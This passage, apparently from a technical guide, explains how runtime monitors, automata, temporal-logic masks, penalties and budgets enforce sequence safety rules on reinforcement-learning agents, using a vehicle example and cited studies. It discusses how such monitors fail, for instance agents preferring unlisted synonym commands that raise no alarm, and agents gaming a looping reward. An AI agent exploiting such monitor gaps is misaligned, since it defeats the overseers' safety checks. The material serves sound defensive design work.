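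If the risks may not be independent, the designer can add the probabilities. The sum never understates the chance of at least one harm, and here it is 20%, slightly above the 18.1% for independent risks. The total must include actions that turned out to be harmless. If the monitor reset the total to zero after every hour without harm, the agent could keep taking 0.1% risks indefinitely and would almost certainly cause harm eventually.

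### A monitor for the vehicle

The vehicle rule forbids a combination in any order, but in a real vehicle the effects of d, v and b can also be reversed. Three more commands do this: d′ takes the vehicle off the route among people, v′ restores normal speed, and b′ restores automatic braking. With d, v, b and n, that makes seven commands.

The three yes-or-no entries are now flags that a command can turn off as well as on: D (on a route among people), V (speed raised) and B (braking suspended). All three are off if the vehicle starts away from people, at normal speed and with its automatic braking on. The monitor processes each command in three steps.

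1. It turns the matching flag on for d, v or b, turns it off for d′, v′ or b′, and changes nothing for n.
2. If all three flags are now on, it reports a breach, and this verdict stands for the rest of the run.
3. Otherwise it stores the flags and waits for the next command.

The flags D, V and B, written in that order as three digits, give eight states, from 000 to the forbidden 111. A single command can complete a breach only from 110, 101 or 011.

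The monitor needs all eight states. Any two allowed states differ in at least one flag, say D. If the vehicle then issues v and b, it breaches the prohibition if D was on but not if D was off. A monitor that merged the two states would get one of these cases wrong.

### The same rule as an automaton and as a formula

A *finite automaton* consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and a set of marked states. For the vehicle, the states are the eight flag combinations, the start is 000, the inputs are the seven commands, and the marked state is 111. Once the automaton is in 111, every command keeps it there, because nothing the vehicle does later can undo a breach.

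Raman and colleagues describe a general way to build such a machine. They start with an automaton that describes only the safe sequences and so has no next state for some commands. The designer adds one marked state and sends every missing transition to it, and no command leads out of it. A program called a supervisor then disables any command that would lead to the marked state, and the learned policy chooses among the rest.

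The following runs contain the same four commands in a different order.

| Step | Allowed run | State | Forbidden run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 100 | d | 100 |
| 2 | v | 110 | v | 110 |
| 3 | d′ | 010 | b | 111 (breach) |
| 4 | b | 011 | d′ | 111 |

In the allowed run, the vehicle leaves the people behind before it suspends its braking, but in the forbidden run it does so one command too late. If the automaton could leave state 111, both runs would end in 011, and a check at the end would not distinguish them.

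*Past-time temporal logic* expresses the same rule as a formula about the steps so far. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- "yesterday X" means that X was true at the previous step.
- "X since Y" means that Y was true at some step, and X has been true at every step after that, up to and including now.
- "once X" means that X has been true at some step so far.
- "always X" means that X has been true at every step so far.

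Flag D is on exactly when "(not d′) since d" is true: the vehicle has received d and has not received d′ since. The full rule is therefore:

always not ( ((not d′) since d) and ((not v′) since v) and ((not b′) since b) )

At step 3 of the forbidden run, all three "since" clauses are true, so the rule is broken. At step 4, d′ makes the clause for D false again, but "always" still covers step 3, so the formula stays false. "Always" therefore has the same effect as making state 111 inescapable.

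Researchers currently use both automata and temporal logic to write rules over sequences. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the memory a safety rule needs through a type of monitor that includes finite automata as a special case. Without this memory, the paper notes, a shield may be unable to determine which actions are still safe. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours temporal logic partly because it compiles easily into automata.

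### Why rules about the past suit a monitor

When an agent is about to act, a monitor can always tell whether a rule about the past has been broken, because the full history is available. It may have to wait to evaluate a rule about the future, since the outcome can depend on events that haven't happened yet.

The monitor also does not need to store the full history. "X since Y" is true now if Y is true now, or if X is true now and "X since Y" was true one step ago. For the vehicle, this is the update the monitor made in its first step, where D is on if the current command is d, or if D was already on and the current command is not d′.

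*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for safe reinforcement learning on this property. The designer writes one past-time formula for each action, and the agent may take an action only if that action's formula is true of the history. For the vehicle, the formula for b would be "not (D and V)", with each flag written out as a "since" clause. Before choosing, the agent receives a *mask*, the list of actions currently allowed.

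The monitor updates the mask using only the current observations and the truth value of each part of each formula at the previous step. The computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the formulas and does not depend on how long the agent has been running. The formulas can also use different facts from those the agent observes, so a safety team can write the mask without redesigning the agent.

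Varricchione and colleagues compare masks with shields, which block or replace actions using a model of what can happen next. In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must neither run empty nor fill up, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. With a shield, the designer can state these requirements directly as a rule about the future, and the shield's construction determines which actions are safe, whereas with a mask the designer has to work that out first. Their mask formula permits opening the valve only at 93 litres or below, since three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second could bring the tank to 99.

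The shield is convenient, but the time to construct one can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule (as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, for example). With a mask, the number of states the learner must distinguish grows exponentially at worst, and the monitor stores only one truth value for each part of the formulas.

Varricchione and colleagues also prove that for every shield there is a mask that allows exactly the same actions, but only if the mask can read the state of the shield's model of the environment. The proof derives the mask's formulas from a finished shield. This shows that past-time formulas can express the result of looking ahead, but a designer without a shield still has to look ahead some other way.

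They ran two experiments in simulated 5 × 5 grid worlds. In the first, a robot served drinks and snacks to four guests. It was not allowed to give alcohol to children or to give anyone more than one drink or one snack. However, it could not tell children from adults and did not remember whom it had served. The mask tracked these facts and controlled the "serve" action. The comparison agent instead received extra rewards for obeying the same rules, and it broke them a median of 164.5 times across ten training runs. The mask's design prevents such violations. The masked agent also learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and earned a higher median reward.

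In the second experiment, a boat was supposed to sail clockwise laps past four checkpoints, but it could collect reward by going back and forth over one of them. The mask used the formula "(not (north or west)) since (south or east)" to allow a move west only if the last checkpoint the boat had passed was the southern or eastern one, and it restricted the other directions similarly. After 200,000 training steps, the masked agent sailed correct laps, while the unmasked agent scored 0, making as many moves in the wrong direction as in the right one.

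The boat's mask nearly prescribes the right route, so its success shows that a sequence rule can close a loophole the designer already knows about. Neither experiment tests whether designers write correct formulas for a complicated prohibition.

### Rules that need more than finite memory or more than one run

A finite automaton cannot express a rule that depends on a count with no upper limit. One such rule is that a vehicle may never unload more crates than it has loaded. Because an automaton has a finite number of states, two different numbers of loaded crates, say 300 and 500, must leave it in the same state. The rule allows the vehicle to then unload 400 crates if it has loaded 500 but not if it has loaded 300, yet the automaton gives the same result in both cases.

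Physical limits often remove the problem. If the vehicle holds at most 20 crates, an automaton with 21 states for the possible loads and one for a breach is enough. In software, a counter large enough for any real run works in practice. Totals that involve fractions, such as accumulated risk, also need rounding, and rounding each increment up makes the monitor stop the agent too early rather than too late.

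Past-time temporal logic can express slightly fewer rules than automata can, because it cannot count in cycles. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether someone has pressed a switch an even number of times, but no formula built from the operators above can.

Other requirements concern more than one trajectory, so a monitor cannot check them however much memory it has. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named them *hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule allows or forbids each trajectory on its own, whereas a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of trajectories a system can produce.

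The test for intent described earlier, in which the designer moves the people in a simulation and watches whether the vehicle follows them, checks a hyperproperty. Either run might look innocent alone, and only comparing the two shows that the vehicle's route depends on where the people are. A monitor on board the vehicle cannot make this comparison because it observes only one run.

Limits on averages and rates across runs raise the same difficulty. A constrained Markov decision process limits the *expected* total cost. If nine runs have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 100, the average meets a limit of 10, even though one run reached ten times that. A monitor that tracks the running total would have stopped that run at 10, so a designer who needs the limit to hold in every run should write it as a sequence rule.

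An accumulated-risk rule partly connects the two kinds of limit. If every run stays within a true accumulated risk of 1%, harm will occur in at most 1% of runs on average. The monitor can enforce this rule one run at a time, but its enforcement is only as accurate as the risk estimates for each action.

### Writing the rule or learning it from examples

Whoever writes a formal rule must understand both the prohibition and the notation. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, observes that people understand "never collide" intuitively but that a formal version is often tedious to write. Road safety also includes many traffic rules besides avoiding collisions. Even the collision rule has to be tight, because under a loose one a program may be able to prove only trivial actions safe, such as standing still at a city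 junction.

The alternative is to have people label trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable and let a program search for a rule that separates the two groups. The labellers can then recognise a breach without having to define one. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a 2025 survey of such methods, points out that it is always possible to fit the labelled trajectories with a rule that lists the differences between them, but that such a rule overfits and misses the general pattern.

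A shorter formula can also be wrong if the sample is one-sided. Suppose every labelled breach of the vehicle rule ends in b. The program may choose "no b while D and V are on", which agrees with every label but allows the vehicle to suspend its braking first, then enter the village and speed up.

Learning temporal formulas is also computationally hard, as *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes, and recent tests are still small. For example, *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) uses 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable traces per task, each six steps long.

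*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which traces to present. The program starts with ten labelled traces and keeps every formula up to a certain size that agrees with them. It then picks two of the remaining formulas, finds a trace on which they disagree, and asks a teacher to label it, which eliminates at least one formula.

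The program recovered all 36 target rules in every run when it compared all the remaining candidates. It needed 16.2 labels on average when traces could be any sequence of events, and 12.5 in four simulated environments, where only physically possible traces were available. When it compared only the top three candidates in each round, it often stopped too early. In the simulated environments, it then succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the order of comparison.

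Random testing rarely exposed the resulting errors. Testing each of 135 wrong rules from the environments on 60 random traces exposed only 3 of them, and using 300 traces exposed 21. The undetected rules disagreed with the correct rule on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, but a trained agent's reward may steer it towards those runs.

The teacher could also offer hints about what kind of rule was missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. When the program used wrong hints to narrow its search, it recovered the right rule in only 43 of 80 runs in the environments, even though it compared all the remaining candidates.

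These results used a simulated teacher that never mislabelled a trace and rules of size 7 or less, where each operator and each basic condition counts as one. The vehicle rule without clearing commands can be written as "d never occurs, or v never occurs, or b never occurs", which has size 8. A single search up to size 9 generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The version with clearing commands is longer, so this method would struggle to learn even the simple example used here.

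In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) train a neural network to recognise breaches instead of defining them with a formula. At each step, the network updates a numerical summary of the history and produces a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. This has the same form as accumulated risk, except that the factors are learned from labelled trajectories rather than from a separate estimate of each action's danger.

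In most of the tests, a simulator accepted a trajectory if its total cost was at most 25. The network received only the verdicts, without the costs or the limit. On eight simulated movement tasks, agents trained with its estimates kept their average cost below 25, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task. Agents trained with a simpler network that also learned only from verdicts exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks.

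Wrong labels did more damage on some tasks than others. When 5% of the labels on 1,000 trajectories were wrong, the average cost for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rose from 18.0 to 33.9. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to up to 10% noise, which fits the other three tasks they tested but not Hopper. In a small trial where a person labelled 100 trajectories per training run, the agent stayed upright in about two-thirds of its test runs, compared with half for the best alternative.

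A handwritten rule usually fails because its author overlooked a case, and a reviewer who notices the omission can correct the line responsible. A reviewer can also read a learned formula, but its errors occur where labelled examples were scarce. A neural estimate has no line to correct, so the only option is to collect more labels.

For a prohibition like the vehicle's, with few conditions and serious consequences, a handwritten rule is the better choice. Learning is more useful for a limit that people can recognise but not quantify, such as how far a car may leave its lane to avoid a pothole. A designer can also combine the two. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) learns the task from demonstrations and joins the result to a handwritten safety automaton. Joining them only after learning changes the learned probabilities unpredictably, so the paper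 also offers a version that applies the safety rule during learning.

### Common drafting errors

Most mistakes in handwritten rules leave a recognisable trace in the logs.

| Error | In the vehicle rule | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clearing event | D has no d′ | The monitor raises more false alarms the longer the run lasts, even on empty roads |
| Clearing too early | D goes off when the vehicle is told to leave the village, not when it has left | The position readings still place the vehicle among people while D is off |
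| Unlisted synonym | A command that sets the braking distance to zero does the same as b | The monitor stays silent, and B is off while the vehicle's own status report lists the braking as inactive |
| Window too short | The monitor remembers only the last five commands | Breaches occur with the dangerous commands spaced more than five apart |
| Breach not permanent | Commands can lead out of 111 | The alarm sounds during the run, but the end-of-run check passes |

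Unlisted synonyms are the most dangerous of these, because the monitor raises no alarm. During training, an agent may come to prefer the unlisted command because nothing blocks it. Setting the flags from measured effects, such as the actual brake status, covers these synonyms. If the readings arrive late, the monitor can turn a flag on as soon as it receives either the command or the reading, and turn it off only when the reading confirms the change.

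A rule that covers only a short window of actions can miss the behaviour it is meant to prevent. For example, Raman and colleagues want to stop a delivery robot from making U-turns, as on a one-way route, and define a U-turn as two consecutive left turns or two consecutive right turns. A robot that turns left, drives one square forward and turns left again complies with this rule but still ends up facing the way it came. A rule that tracked the robot's heading would catch both manoeuvres.

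A rule can also be impossible to enforce because some events are outside the agent's control. Raman and colleagues borrow a test for this from control theory, and a designer can apply it before training. A supervisor can enforce a rule in full only if no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. Suppose a fault can switch off the vehicle's automatic braking. In state 110, the fault leads directly to 111, and the supervisor has no command to block. The least restrictive enforceable rule must therefore also forbid 110, which means forbidding d together with v. In the three-command runs counted earlier, that stricter rule excluded 12 harmless sequences.

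Roy and Huang's method of finding a trace on which two formulas disagree could also help people review a handwritten rule. Given one draft with clearing commands and one without, a program would find that the shortest runs on which they differ have four commands, such as d d′ v b. The people responsible for the prohibition could then decide, without reading either formula, whether a vehicle that has left the village may speed up and suspend its braking.

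## Training an agent under a sequence rule

The monitor tracks the flags D, V and B, but an agent cannot learn to obey the vehicle rule unless it receives them too. The designer must also decide whether training should weigh a penalty for breaches against reward, limit breaches, or block the actions that would cause them.

### Why an agent without memory cannot learn the rule

Suppose the learner observes only the vehicle's location and issues two commands at a depot before the vehicle sets off. The vehicle is in the same place after v b as after n n, so the learner receives the same state. If it then issues d, it completes a breach after v b but not after n n. A learned policy chooses commands from the state alone, so it must issue d with the same probability p in both cases.

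If each history occurs in half of the runs, p/2 of all runs end in a breach and (1 − p)/2 give up a harmless route through the village. Setting p to 0 prevents every breach, but then no run can use the route. With p at 0.5, a quarter of runs end in a breach and another quarter give up the harmless route. The agent could instead avoid issuing v and b together at the depot, but then it could never drive fast over empty ground with the braking off, which the rule allows. More training doesn't help, because the learner can't distinguish the two histories.

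*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when an agent lacks this kind of information. The agents had to keep the total cost of each run within a budget, and normally received the remaining budget as part of the state. In a simulated double pendulum, an agent trained without the remaining budget stayed well below its limit and did its task worse. In a simpler pendulum task, removing this information did little harm. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given moment hardly varied between runs. A designer who tests only on runs this similar could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent needs no memory.

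### Adding the monitor's memory to the state

The solution is to pair each location with the monitor's state. With 100 locations and 8 combinations of flags, the agent has 100 × 8 = 800 states. The depot is now (depot, 011) after v b and (depot, 000) after n n. This makes the rule a per-action rule, as it was for the earlier checker that stored three yes-or-no entries.

This construction is still standard. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for teams of agents, adding to the state an automaton for the remaining part of each task. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) derives a separate safety condition for each automaton state. For the vehicle, the condition would be "no b" in state 110, and there would be no condition in state 000, so the agent has nothing to learn about safety until two flags are on.

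Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a neural network to compress the automaton's state into about log₂ *n* numbers, where *n* is the number of states. Eight states become three numbers, as many as the vehicle has flags. They compared agents that received these numbers as input with agents that did not, in twelve environments from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. All the agents trained under a limit on expected cost. The extra input reduced the cost accumulated during training in eleven environments and the violations at the end of training in nine.

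The paper reports that agents with the input did better on return or cost, and no worse on the other, in six of the twelve environments when cost is totaled over training. The count falls to four when cost is measured by violations at the end of training. The Safety Gym rule is also a weak test of memory. It forbids touching a hazard, and the automaton tracks only the distance to the nearest one, which the robot's sensors already measure, so the gain there came from a convenient summary of current information.

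The memory needed to track rules grows quickly as rules are added. A second, unrelated rule with eight monitor states raises the vehicle's total to 6,400 states, and a third raises it to 51,200. The Q-learning method of Raman and colleagues keeps a separate table of action values for every combination of automaton states, so three such rules would need 512 tables. The agent has to visit each combination often enough to fill in its table. Rules that share flags need fewer combinations. If three rules refer to only five different flags between them, 2⁵ = 32 combinations are enough.

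A neural network can apply some of what it learns about one combination to others, and a running total adds only one number to its input. But Sootla and colleagues warn that adding a variable for every limit may scale poorly, and that methods without the extra variables may need less experience.

### Penalties and their price

The simplest objective subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

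Here c is 1 if the action completes a breach and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. If λ is too small, the agent learns to breach even though training has worked correctly. For example, if driving through the village with all three flags on gains 5 units of reward and λ is 3, a breach still yields a net reward of 2 units.

To deter every breach, the penalty λ has to exceed the most that any breach can gain, which the designer may not know. If the monitor detects only half of all breaches, the penalty must be twice as large, above 10 in this example. Delay also weakens the penalty. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times the one before, a penalty of 6 that arrives ten steps after the breach counts for only 2.1 when the agent decides whether to commit it.

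*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) presents a planner that weighs penalties explicitly. It computes plans from a written model instead of learning, but it faces the same trade-off. In one example, a car has to cross a simulated town where each broken traffic rule carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points. In emergency mode, the planner minimises time first and penalties second. Its plan sends the car down a road marked "Do not enter" and over the speed limit on every stretch, taking 30 time units and incurring 15 points. The other mode reverses the priorities, and its plan obeys every rule but takes 67 time units. A planner that minimised a weighted sum of time and points would choose the illegal route if each point counted for less than about 2.5 time units, since that route saves 37 time units and incurs 15 points.

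Tummala and Inclezan protect people with an absolute constraint rather than a points penalty. It rejects any plan in which the car fails to stop for crossing pedestrians or a stopped school bus. In another of their scenarios, people are crossing the road and the planner is in emergency mode. The car stops for them, but it arrives at the crossing at 85 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 25, because speeding is still penalized only in points. No constraint prohibits the combination of high speed and people ahead.

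Some designers end the run at the first forbidden action and apply a fixed penalty, as in *VAM* (2026), a chess study of training with lists of permitted actions. *VAM* notes that a finite penalty only discourages forbidden actions, and that the best learned policy is certain to avoid them only in the limit of an infinite penalty. Ending the run can even reward a breach if the task penalizes each step. In Raman and colleagues' task, the agent lost 10 points per step until it picked up its first item. A breach that ended such a run with 20 steps to go could save the agent 200 points, which would outweigh a penalty of 100.

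Adding a penalty to the reward also mixes a clear signal with a noisy one. The monitor detects immediately whether an action is permitted, but an agent that sees only the combined reward has to infer this from repeated trials. If rewards have a standard deviation of 10, the agent needs about 45 tries before a penalty of 3 reaches two standard errors. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) blames this mixing for the "terrible performance" of penalties as a way to learn which actions are permitted.

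Raising the penalty for violations eventually hurts performance on the task. Quint and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, Half Cheetah, under a rule against moving a joint back and forth twice in a row. As they raised the penalty from zero across five settings, violations fell from 80.6 to 16.7 per episode but never reached zero. The reward first rose from 1,459 to 2,524, presumably because jerky movement was also inefficient, and then fell to 639.

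### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the price with a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over runs, γ is the discount for later steps, and d is the limit. The usual way to train under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which uses the penalised reward r − λc but raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how much reward the agent can gain from a breach.

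A limit on the average does not limit the breaches in each run, as the earlier example of ten runs showed. If d is 0.01 breaches per episode, without discounting, an agent that breaches the rule about 100 times in 10,000 episodes meets the limit, and the Lagrangian method is not designed to lower the rate further.

An agent that maximises reward will use its allowed breaches where they gain the most reward, so the breaches will not be spread evenly. Sootla and colleagues observed something similar in the double pendulum. Agents trained with two standard constrained methods satisfied the limit on average, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their runs looked like those of an agent with no limit.

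In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) state that their limit per step holds only on average. Their system trains one policy to propose actions and a second to edit the unsafe ones. In simulated robot and racing tasks, its violation rate was as low as one per 2,000 steps, and on some tasks it was up to 200 times lower than that of an unconstrained agent with similar performance. At one violation per 2,000 steps, a vehicle on a 2,000-step journey would still commit one violation on average.

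Discounting can weaken the limit further. With γ at 0.99, a breach at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so an agent that waits until then to breach in every run would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01. If runs have a fixed maximum length, the designer can avoid this by discounting the reward but not the cost.

Setting d to zero requires an average of zero breaches, which means that breaches must have probability zero. But the Lagrangian method can then never lower λ, because the measured cost is never below zero. Every breach during exploration raises the penalty permanently, and the agent may become so cautious that it stops attempting the task.

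*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a condition h(x) ≤ 0 to hold in every state x, rather than on average. The designer can set h to 1 when all three of the vehicle's flags are on and to −1 otherwise, but only if the state includes those flags.

### A budget the agent can see

Sootla and colleagues aim to keep total cost within the limit in every run. Their agent starts with a budget d and observes how much is left:

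z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)

Each action has a cost l, which is never negative. The general version also discounts costs, but the experiments did not. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty at every step once z is negative. For the vehicle that may cross a market ten times, z starts at 10 and drops by 1 with each crossing, so the agent can learn to save crossings for the trips that need them most.

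The paper proves that if the penalty is infinite and some learned policy can achieve a finite cost, the best policy stays within budget with probability 1. Training needs a finite penalty, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 100 in the double pendulum reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 or more produced new outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems.

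They applied the method to three common learning algorithms in the pendulum task, training each five times and testing every trained agent on 100 runs. None of these runs went over budget, but some did with the Lagrangian versions and with CPO, another constrained method. In Safety Gym, which has dozens of state variables, a few of the method's runs exceeded the budget. The two constrained methods exceeded it regularly but performed the task better on average. The guarantee of staying within budget with probability 1 therefore applies to the ideal problem, and the trained agents come close to meeting it.

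Because the budget is part of the state, an agent can also learn to work with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. These agents kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60. An operator could then tighten the limit for a particular mission without retraining. The method does not prevent breaches during training, and the researchers did not test it with several limits at once.

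A budget works for running totals and accumulated risk, but it cannot replace the flags in a rule about combinations. The vehicle's cost is zero until the action that completes the combination, so z stays at its starting value no matter how many flags are on. An agent that observed only its location and z could not tell v b from n n, just as it could not without z.

### Removing forbidden actions

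Raman and colleagues apply a mask during Q-learning, using the automaton's state q alongside the ordinary state s:

Q(s, q, a) ← Q(s, q, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′) − Q(s, q, a)]

Here α controls how far each experience shifts the estimate, and s′ and q′ are the states that follow. The agent picks only from the actions allowed in q, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ allowed in q′. In their task every step has a negative reward. If all estimates start at zero, a forbidden action keeps its estimate of zero because the agent never tries it, while the estimates of the actions it does try fall below zero. Taking the maximum over all actions would then make states with forbidden actions seem more valuable than they are.

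Raman and colleagues tested an agent on a grid, where it had to collect three items in order and bring them back under the rule against U-turns. If it accidentally dropped the first item, it had to put down the other two and collect all three again in order. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps. By the end, it completed the task about 95% of the time while still choosing at random in 1.9% of steps. When the random choices were turned off, it completed the task every time. Raman and colleagues did not compare their method with another. Since the mask prevents every breach by design, the result shows that an agent can learn the task under these constraints, at least on a small grid.

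*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes a case in which an agent manages consumption by choosing "on" or "off" in each period, and the law limits how often it may choose "off". The masks allowed "off" only when predicted consumption was above a threshold, and the study compared several thresholds. Without a mask, the agent failed to learn an effective policy, however accurate the predictions were. The threshold helps the agent save "off" for periods of high predicted consumption, but it does not count uses, so enforcing the legal limit also requires a counter.

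A mask can also come from a separate phase of learning. Westley and Rens, in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (2025), first identify which actions are safe in each state and then train the agent on its task using only those actions. In a simulated taxi, a bank-robber game and a pole-balancing task, this led to fewer violations than standard Q-learning, but sometimes also to lower reward. One version calculates the safe actions by looking one step ahead. The other learns them from trial runs, which lets it account for violations further in the future, and it did consistently better in the taxi task. The trial runs involve violations, so Westley and Rens suggest doing this phase in simulation.

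The test for a safe action measures how far the chance of violating each constraint exceeds a tolerance, then averages these excesses over all the constraints. This is risky when there are many constraints. With ten constraints and zero tolerance, an action that is certain to violate exactly one scores only 0.1, and passes if the threshold is 0.1. Testing each constraint separately avoids this problem.

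### Penalties and masks compared on sequence rules

Quint and colleagues tested both approaches in three Atari games, using rules that depend on a sequence of moves. One rule forbade dithering, such as moving left, right, left and right. Another forbade overactuation, or moving in the same direction four times in a row. Each move is harmless alone, so breaking either rule is a small cumulative-action failure. The agents used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. All of them received the automaton's state as an extra input, except for a baseline agent that trained without any rule. The table gives violations per 100 steps after training.

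| Game and rule | No rule | Penalty | Mask in training only | Mask in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, overactuation | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.092 | 0 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0.0073 | 0 |
| Seaquest, overactuation | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, overactuation | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.008 | 0 |

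The penalty column shows the settings with the fewest violations, while the mask columns show the settings with the highest reward, so small differences between the columns mean little. The baseline had neither a penalty nor the extra input, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Penalties reduced violations in all six cases and brought them to zero, after rounding, in one. The mask brought them to zero in all six while it was on. When it was removed after training, the Breakout agents still rarely broke the rules, but the Space Invaders agent overactuated more often than one that had never trained under the rule. A likely reason is that an agent that can never take a forbidden action gets no evidence that the action is bad. Its estimate for that action comes from situations where it was allowed, and may well be favourable.

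Adding the mask only after training also gave zero violations, with rewards close to those of agents trained with it. A team with a trained agent can therefore add a mask without retraining it, though it should check that the agent can still do its job. In the three games, the agent always had at least one permitted move. Where an agent could run out of permitted moves, the mask needs to look ahead, as a shield does.

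For the vehicle, masking the command that would complete the forbidden sequence is the natural choice, since n is always available and the designer knows the rule exactly. A visible budget is better suited to the market crossings, where the agent has to decide how to use a limited total, and a mask can block the eleventh crossing. Penalties and average limits make sense for side effects that people are willing to accept for better task performance, such as brake wear.

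### Breaches too rare to learn from

An agent can learn from penalties only if it breaches the rule during training, and breaches can be too rare to have much effect. If one training run in 10,000 contains a breach and the algorithm updates after every 100 runs, 99% of updates involve no breach. Under the Lagrangian method, λ then stays at or near zero. The logged cost curve also stays at zero apart from an occasional isolated spike, so it looks just as it would if the agent had learned to follow the rule.

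A count of visits to each monitor state distinguishes the two. If the vehicle has hardly ever been in 110, 101 or 011, its clean record is no evidence of how it behaves there. Because the flags are part of the state, a designer using a simulator can start some runs with two flags already on, so that one more command completes the breach. For a running total, the designer can get the same effect by drawing the starting budget at random. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* varies the sequence of subgoals to expose the agent to more of the state space, and its training was unstable without this.

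### Blame that falls only on the last command

The agent receives the penalty only when it takes the action that completes the violation, though d, v and b all contributed. For the vehicle, penalizing only the last action is often right. In state 110 the agent can always choose n, so reaching 110 was harmless and b is the only mistake.

If the learner doesn't observe the flags, assigning the penalty to the last command teaches it to avoid b in general, so it stops suspending the braking even on empty roads. In the logs, use of b falls at the same rate in every monitor state, including 000, where it should not fall at all.

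Earlier commands are partly responsible for a breach if the agent cannot fully control what happens next. While an agent still explores at random, waiting in 110 is dangerous. With seven commands and random choices in 1.9% of steps, the chance of picking b by accident is about 0.27% per step, or 24% over 100 steps. A fault that switches off the braking creates the same danger after training. An agent with this problem spends a growing share of its time in the two-flag states, and its breaches rise and fall with the exploration rate or the fault rate. Random choices were the cause if the breaches stop when the designer turns exploration off, but if they continue, the agent has not learned to stay away from the two-flag states.

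Quint and colleagues add a cost to moves that bring a violation closer. They estimate a danger level Φ(q) for each automaton state, which rises towards 1 as the expected time to the next violation shrinks. Each move from q to q′ then adds a cost proportional to γΦ(q′) − Φ(q). Suppose Φ is 0.25 with one flag on and 0.5 with two, and γ is close to 1. Turning on the second flag adds about 0.25 to the cost, and turning it off subtracts about the same. Because these changes cancel out, the method is designed to give an earlier warning without changing the best learned policy. In Safety Gym, it improved the return for a given level of cost only when the penalty was small.

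*RLAF* (2025) uses the automaton to rank trajectory segments and trains a reward function on the rankings, so that whole sequences are rewarded or penalized. It reports better results than several methods with hand-set rewards, in grid worlds and continuous tasks. However, the rankings influence the agent only through the learned reward, so it may still carry out a badly ranked sequence if that brings enough reward elsewhere.

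### A rule so strict that the task fails

An agent that does nothing breaks few rules. Westley and Rens give the example of a self-driving car that seeks only the safest action and never leaves its parking space. Something similar happened in the Safety Gym task Car-Goal2. The agent with the automaton's state had only 1.1% of the violations of an unconstrained agent, which on its own would look like one of the best results in the study, but it also earned only 0.5% of the return.

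In the vehicle's logs, the sign is a breach count of zero, a flat return and a growing share of n commands. The rule may leave no way to complete the task, or the penalty may have made the agent too cautious to find one. Quint and colleagues warn of this excessive caution when large penalties apply from the start of training, before the agent has learned how to earn any reward.

A designer with a map of the vehicle's possible moves can check before training whether the agent can reach the goal without breaking the rule. A program searches the 800 combined states for a path from the start to the goal that never enters 111, which takes a fraction of a second. If there is no such path, training won't help, and the people responsible for the prohibition have to change either the rule or the task. If there is one, the designer can start with a smaller penalty in simulation and increase it as the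 agent improves, or replace the penalty with a mask. A designer who uses a mask can also log how many commands remain available at each step. If n is the only one left for long stretches, the mask is probably stricter than the rule.

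## Blocking the completing action while the agent runs

Training alone rarely guarantees that an agent will never issue the command that completes a breach, so a program outside the learned policy has to block that command at run time. Some rules can't be enforced this way, because the final step in breaking them is an event that no program can prevent. The designer then has to enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless behaviour.

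### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

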